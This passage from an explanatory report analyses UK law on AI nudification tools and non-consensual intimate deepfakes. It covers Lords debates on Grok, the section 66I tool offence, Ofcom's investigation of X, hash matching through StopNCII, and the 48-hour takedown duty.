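Kidron proposed a more direct duty for child abuse images. Her amendment would have required online services, including providers of large language models, to assess whether people could use them to make such images, report any risk within two working days and agree on measures within 14. Companies not covered by the Online Safety Act could have faced penalties of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. Hansard's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026) records Kidron citing an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that people had used Grok to make at least 23,000 images featuring children. She argued that Grok was a mainstream product, and that an offence for purpose-built tools would miss most of the services involved.

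Hanson argued that the amendment would duplicate existing regulation and create legal uncertainty. The Lords rejected it by 145 votes to 121 on 2 March 2026. According to Hansard, Kidron said that ministers had deliberately narrowed one of her earlier proposals so that the child abuse offence covered only files made exclusively for that purpose. The word "exclusively" does not appear in section 72, so a court could read the section more widely than Kidron feared. But Levitt's assurance that the abusive use need not be the primary one covered only the adult offence, not section 72. Ministers' main proposal for chatbots such as Grok was to extend the Online Safety Act.

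When a model is released openly, more than one person may be responsible for how it is used. A developer may publish a general image model, and someone else may then train it on pornography until it reliably undresses people in photographs. That second person commits one offence by adapting the model and another by sharing the altered version. The alteration is often a small add-on file, which is covered as information in electronic form. The original developer has a good argument that it supplied the model for general use. However, it cannot add filters to copies that people have already downloaded, so it would have to take any reasonable steps before release. These might include removing sexual images from the training data or testing how easily others could restore the model's ability to produce them. The Internet Watch Foundation wants companies to evaluate and safeguard all models before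 releasing them, which section 66I encourages but does not directly require.

### App stores, hosts and advertisers

An app store that distributes a nudification app could be supplying it. Section 66K protects internet service providers, which the Act defines broadly enough to include any provider of a service over the internet. A provider that only carries data or makes temporary technical copies does not commit the offence. Nor does a provider that stores a tool for a user, if it did not know what the tool was when it received it and promptly removes it or disables access on finding out.

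This protection suits a website where developers upload models without prior checks. If a victim reports an add-on file made to undress people, the website must act promptly or lose the protection. App stores are in a weaker position if their staff review each app before publishing it, because a reviewer may have known from the start what the app does. The protection also covers only storing information, and a court might decide that a store does more than that when it recommends an app and takes a share of the price.

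How the offence applies to advertising is less clear. A nudification company that buys an advert is offering to supply its tool, but the social network that displays the advert may only be passing on that offer. The protection for hosts does not clearly cover the network either, because it applies to stored information that is or contains a generator, and an advert usually only links to one. Prosecutors could still argue that a network which knowingly sells such adverts is helping someone else to commit the offence. In most cases the Online Safety Act is likely to matter more. According to Hansard, Jones told MPs that once the tool offence was in force, social media services would have to take down content that supplies these tools and search engines would have to make links to them less visible.

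### Websites run from abroad

The offence is hardest to enforce against foreign citizens who run a nudification website from another country. Section 66I covers acts abroad by UK nationals, companies incorporated in the UK and UK associations, so it still applies to a British developer working from Spain or a London company that moves its servers overseas. That rule does not cover foreign operators. A court in England might decide that they supply a tool there when they sell it to customers there, but police would still have to identify them and persuade another country to extradite them.

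The offence may also leave a gap within the United Kingdom. It applies only in England and Wales, as Hanson and Levitt told Lord Davies, and the rule on acts abroad covers acts outside the United Kingdom. A developer who makes a tool in Glasgow may therefore commit no offence under section 66I until somebody in England or Wales can obtain it.

In the Lords, Bertin raised the problem of foreign apps and urged ministers to reopen the Online Safety Act to deal with it. Levitt agreed that regulation reached much further than criminal law and said the discussions would continue. She called the ban the first of its kind in the world, which means foreign police may have no equivalent offence to investigate. Earlier in the same debate, Bertin had warned that announcing that a ban on nudification technology was "done" could give victims false hope, according to Hansard.

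Operators can also close a website and reopen it under another name. This helps anonymous owners overseas considerably, because each new address has to be found and reported again, but a British owner whom police have identified can still be prosecuted because the tool offence applies to the people involved. Operators do sometimes respond to legal pressure, as two did in April 2024 by withdrawing from the UK. Those who want British customers now risk prosecution if they travel to the UK, and the companies that host, list or advertise their tools have their own legal reasons to drop them.

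## What online services must do, and how Ofcom has enforced it

Since 17 March 2025, social networks, pornography sites and other services that let users share content have had a legal duty to protect people in the UK from intimate images, real or fabricated, posted without consent. The duty also applies to foreign companies whose services have significant numbers of UK users, so Ofcom can act against a website even when the police cannot bring its owners to court.

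### The duties on illegal content

A provider must first assess how likely its users are to encounter illegal content. It must then take proportionate measures to prevent them from encountering content that involves a priority offence, such as sharing an intimate image, and to reduce the risk that people will use the service to commit one. If such content gets through, the provider's systems must minimise how long it stays up and remove it swiftly once the provider knows about it. Users also need an easy way to report it, as Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains.

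These duties concern a company's systems. If a man posts a fake nude of his colleague on a social network, Ofcom examines whether the company assessed the risk and took proportionate precautions. It does not rule on the picture itself. Evidence of a breach would be weak if one deepfake appeared on the site and strong if thousands did in a week.

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it in the UK. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it was unlikely to seek blocking orders routinely, because the legal bar is high and blocking a site can restrict freedom of expression.

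The list of priority offences does not yet include the creation offence or the request offence. Ministers promised during the Grok controversy to add the creation offence, but in June the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) still described this as a future change, and said the request offence would be added too. Ministers do not appear to have announced a start date. The change would matter most for forums where men post ordinary photographs of women and ask strangers to digitally undress them. These threads may contain no intimate images, but once the request offence is on the list, forums will have to take measures to prevent the requests themselves.

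### The investigation of X

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 about the sexualised pictures that people were making with Grok, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It set out to examine whether X had properly assessed the risks to its users, prevented them from seeing intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material, removed such material quickly, and kept children away from pornography. The following week it sent X legally binding requests for information.

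On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case by dropping the part about X's duties to protect children, without making any finding on them. It had found that some accounts could reach pornography behind X's age gate without proving that the user was an adult, and X fixed the fault as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom said the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the case.

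The case now concerns only X's duties on illegal content. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke them, it must issue a provisional notice with its evidence and let X respond before it makes a final decision. Ofcom had not announced a provisional notice by 14 October, nine months after it opened the case, and had promised only a further update later in the year. Any fine is therefore unlikely before 2027.

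That is slow for people whose pictures spread within hours. Ofcom says that investigations typically take months, that the Act entitles a company to a full hearing, and that a fair process produces decisions that "stick". A company with X's resources could challenge a rushed fine in court. But Ofcom's reasons are less convincing as a justification for making victims wait so long for a provisional view.

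The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. It is examining whether the companies used people's personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently when they developed and ran Grok, and whether they built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images. The ICO can consider how Grok makes an image, whereas much of Ofcom's power depends on what happens to the image afterwards.

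### Chatbots outside the Act

People can use Grok on X, where its images may appear in public posts, or through a separate service run by xAI. Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by xAI's service. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, commented that seeing why Ofcom pursued X but not xAI takes more than a superficial understanding of the Act.

The reason is that Parliament wrote the illegal content duties for material that users share with each other or find through a search service. A chatbot that invents a picture and shows it only to the person who asked for it does neither. The position depends on how each service works:

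| What the service does | Duties under the Online Safety Act |
|---|---|
| Lets users see pictures that others have made with the chatbot | Illegal content duties for the shared pictures |
| Searches several websites or databases to answer a user | Illegal content duties for the search results |
| Generates pornography for one user, without sharing or searching | Age checks to keep children out |
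| Does none of these things | None |

A man who asks a private chatbot for a nude image of his colleague can commit the creation offence, but the Act does not require the provider to stop the chatbot from making the image. If the chatbot can make pornography, the provider only has to check that users are adults. In February, Ofcom was considering whether to investigate xAI over its age checks.

Hanson and Levitt acknowledged that the Online Safety Act applied unevenly to generative AI. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State amend the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal AI-generated content and AI services that people use to commit priority offences. Ministers could give chatbot providers, including those based abroad, the same duties as social networks and let Ofcom fine them. The power took effect on 29 April 2026, but it imposes no duties by itself.

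Some press reports did not make this distinction. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) reported that the Act already required chatbots such as Grok to protect users from sexual deepfakes. As of early December 2026, ministers do not appear to have used the power. They must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December, unless they present draft regulations first.

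The breadth of the power has also drawn criticism. It lets ministers amend almost any provision of the Online Safety Act by regulation, and a critic interviewed for Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* objected to using such wide-ranging powers for this purpose. Both Houses must approve the regulations, but they cannot amend them line by line as they can a bill. The government wanted a power that could cover services with very different designs, but it could have met some of the criticism by writing the basic duty into the Act and leaving only the technical details to ministers.

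### Fines over age checks

Ofcom's first penalties against a nudification site were about protecting children from seeing its images, not protecting the women in them. Ofcom's *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* (2025) began in January 2025 and covered the adult sector. In November 2025 Ofcom fined Itai Tech, the company behind the nudification site Undress.cc, £50,000 for having no age checks and £5,000 for failing to answer a request for information.

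Ofcom later imposed larger fines elsewhere in the sector. In September 2026 it fined a pornography provider £700,000 for the same failure and £30,000 for not answering an information request, and the site introduced age checks (Ofcom, 2026).

Age checks stop some teenagers from using nudification sites on their classmates. They do not protect an adult whose colleague uploads her photograph, because a site can verify every customer's age and still sell fake nudes of women who never consented. Since June 2026, the tool offence has given police a more direct way to act against such a business.

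### How hash matching works

Platforms can block known images automatically by comparing digital fingerprints, called hashes. The best-known database for adults is StopNCII.org, which SWGfL runs. Suppose the woman in the holiday photograph has found the fake nude and saved a copy:

1. She selects the picture on her own phone or computer, and StopNCII's software calculates its hash there.
2. She submits the hash to the database. The picture itself never leaves her device.
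3. Platforms that use the database calculate hashes for the pictures on their services and compare them with hers.
4. When a platform finds a match, it reviews the picture or takes it down.

A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, so changing a single pixel prevents a match. Perceptual hashes are similar for pictures that look alike, so they can often match a resized or compressed copy. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) recommend perceptual matching, and allow cryptographic matching only for video, and only when the provider's database does not support perceptual matching.

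Hash matching is much better at stopping later copies of a picture than at stopping a new deepfake. When the man first posts the nude, the database contains no hash of it, so the platform finds no match. The woman cannot submit a hash if she does not know that the picture exists or has no copy of it. Even after she submits one, he can run her photograph through the tool again and get a different body or pose, which may not match.

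Ofcom nevertheless decided in May 2026 to recommend hash matching before it had settled the other safety measures in the same consultation. It cited evidence that the technology already worked on services that used it, and the growth of AI-generated abuse. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) says that providers should use a database at least as good as StopNCII's.

### Which services should use it

The measure came into force on 30 September 2026. It applies to services where users can share pictures or videos, if they are at high risk of intimate image abuse and meet at least one of these conditions:

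- Their main purpose is hosting or distributing pornography.
- They have more than 700,000 monthly users in the UK.
- They store or share files.

It also applies to large services, which Ofcom defines as those with more than seven million monthly UK users, if their risk is medium or high. Providers should check the pictures already on their service within a reasonable time, and new ones before users can see them or as soon as practicable afterwards. A provider can choose another method, but Ofcom expects proof that it is equally effective.

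Scanning everyone's uploads raises a privacy concern. The measure covers only content that users communicate publicly, so it does not require messaging services to scan privately sent pictures. This protects private correspondence but leaves out one of the easiest ways to share a deepfake among colleagues. Providers must also secure the hash database against unauthorised access.

Platforms might also remove lawful pictures. Because StopNCII never receives the image, somebody could submit the hash of an embarrassing but legal photograph to get it taken down. The code therefore treats the first match with an unverified hash as a reason to suspect that the picture is illegal, and the platform should review it before deciding. The platform may then remove later matches automatically if it has enough confidence in the technology. Human moderators should check an appropriate proportion of matches,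 and platforms should remove hashes that turn out to be wrong.

Providers must also decide how similar two hashes need to be to count as a match. A loose setting catches more altered copies but flags more innocent pictures. Ofcom wants providers to record how they weighed the two and review the setting at least every six months. These safeguards address the main ways the system can go wrong, but the code leaves providers to decide how much human checking is "appropriate", and those that want to save money will be tempted to rely on automatic removal.

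### The enforcement programme

Ofcom opened an enforcement programme on 9 September, three weeks before the deadline, and focused on pornography and messaging services. According to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026), it had contacted 25 high-risk services by 26 October, and several were installing StopNCII's system. Ofcom had also opened investigations into the providers of two adult services, which it declined to name because of the nature of the sites. Naming them could send new visitors to look for the images, but secrecy makes it harder for victims to learn that their pictures might be there.

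Several other services blocked users in the UK. This makes a victim's colleagues or family less likely to come across a picture, but people abroad can still see it, and so can anyone in the UK who hides their location with a virtual private network. Ofcom is monitoring the blocks and plans to approach smaller services next. The early response suggests that the threat of enforcement can change companies' behaviour quickly, but Ofcom has not yet published how many images the new systems have stopped.

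### The 48-hour rule

Hash matching helps services find known images, but the victim usually has to report a new one. The general duty to remove illegal content "swiftly" contains no deadline. On 19 February 2026, the UK government announced a 48-hour deadline in *Tech firms will have to take down abusive images within 48 hours*. Baroness Owen, who had campaigned for the creation offence, proposed an amendment on the subject in the Lords, and ministers agreed to bring forward their own (Hanson, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*).

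Section 100 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* requires services to have proportionate systems designed to take down a reported intimate image as soon as reasonably practicable, and within 48 hours at the latest. Search engines have the same deadline to stop users from finding it in their results. To start the clock, the report must:

- state that the content is an intimate image shared without consent;
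- state that the person reporting is the person shown, or is acting for them;
- state that the report is made in good faith and is true as far as that person knows;
- give enough information for the service to find the content;
- include contact details.

Ministers can add further requirements by regulation. According to a UK government policy paper, these regulations follow the negative procedure, so they can become law without a vote in Parliament.

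The 48-hour deadline does not apply if the provider considers the picture not to be an illegal intimate image, or the person reporting it to be neither the person shown nor her representative. For example, a service might reasonably refuse to remove an ordinary bikini photograph. But a reluctant company could also use the exception as an excuse not to remove an image, so the Act requires a faster complaints procedure for people who have reported an intimate image. A friend who finds the deepfake can use the 48-hour process only on the woman's behalf, though the general duty to remove illegal content still applies to the friend's report.

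The duty also covers other content that the provider identifies as "the same, or substantially the same". If someone has posted three slightly different crops of one nude, a single report should be enough for all three once the provider has identified them. The duty does not clearly cover a second fake with a different pose. A report to one platform also does not bind any other, so a woman whose picture has spread to five websites still has to report it to each.

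Ministers brought section 100 into force on 29 June through regulations that TSO's *Daily List no. 126* (2026) records as the first commencement order under the Act. UKTN had reported on 30 April, the day after the Act became law, that platforms were "now legally required" to meet the deadline, but the duty did not yet apply. Although the duty has now applied for more than five months, Ofcom's codes do not yet explain how to meet it. Ofcom has promised to consult on changes by the end of 2026.

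The two-day limit is long, given that users can copy a picture in seconds. Hanson described it as a "backstop", and the Act requires faster removal where reasonably practicable. A large platform with moderators on duty all night would struggle to justify waiting until the 47th hour. But companies may treat two days as their target, because "reasonably practicable" is much harder to measure. A very short limit, however, would give moderators less time to reject false reports.

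Missing the deadline for one picture is not a crime. Ofcom would first have to investigate the provider, find that it had broken its duties and issue a confirmation decision, a final ruling that can order specific steps. If a step concerns intimate images, Ofcom must label it as such, and a provider that then fails to take it without a reasonable excuse commits an offence. Criminal liability is therefore a last resort against companies that defy the regulator, and will be little help to someone who needs a picture removed quickly.

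### Reporting an image once

The government wants a single report from a victim to be enough for every platform to remove an image. Section 103 of the same Act, also in force since 29 June, could make this possible. It lets ministers set up a register of intimate images, require services to remove the registered images and stop users from encountering them, and charge those services fees. Osborne Clarke puts the maximum penalty for breaking these rules at £3 million. Kingsley Napley says ministers could also require internet service providers to share hashes of the images.

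Ministers can also designate "trusted flaggers", organisations or people authorised to report images to platforms and internet access providers. A service could then rely on a specialist's judgement about whether a picture is illegal, and victims would not have to describe the abuse to each company. The Revenge Porn Helpline would be a natural candidate because it already does similar work.

If a national register listed a lawful picture by mistake, every service would remove it, not just one platform. The register would also need strong security, even if it held only hashes, because the records linked to them could reveal who had been a victim. Some websites will ignore the register, so the government has promised guidance on how internet providers should block sites beyond the reach of the Online Safety Act. Until ministers set up the register, a victim can use StopNCII to alert its member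 platforms, but must report the image separately to all the others.
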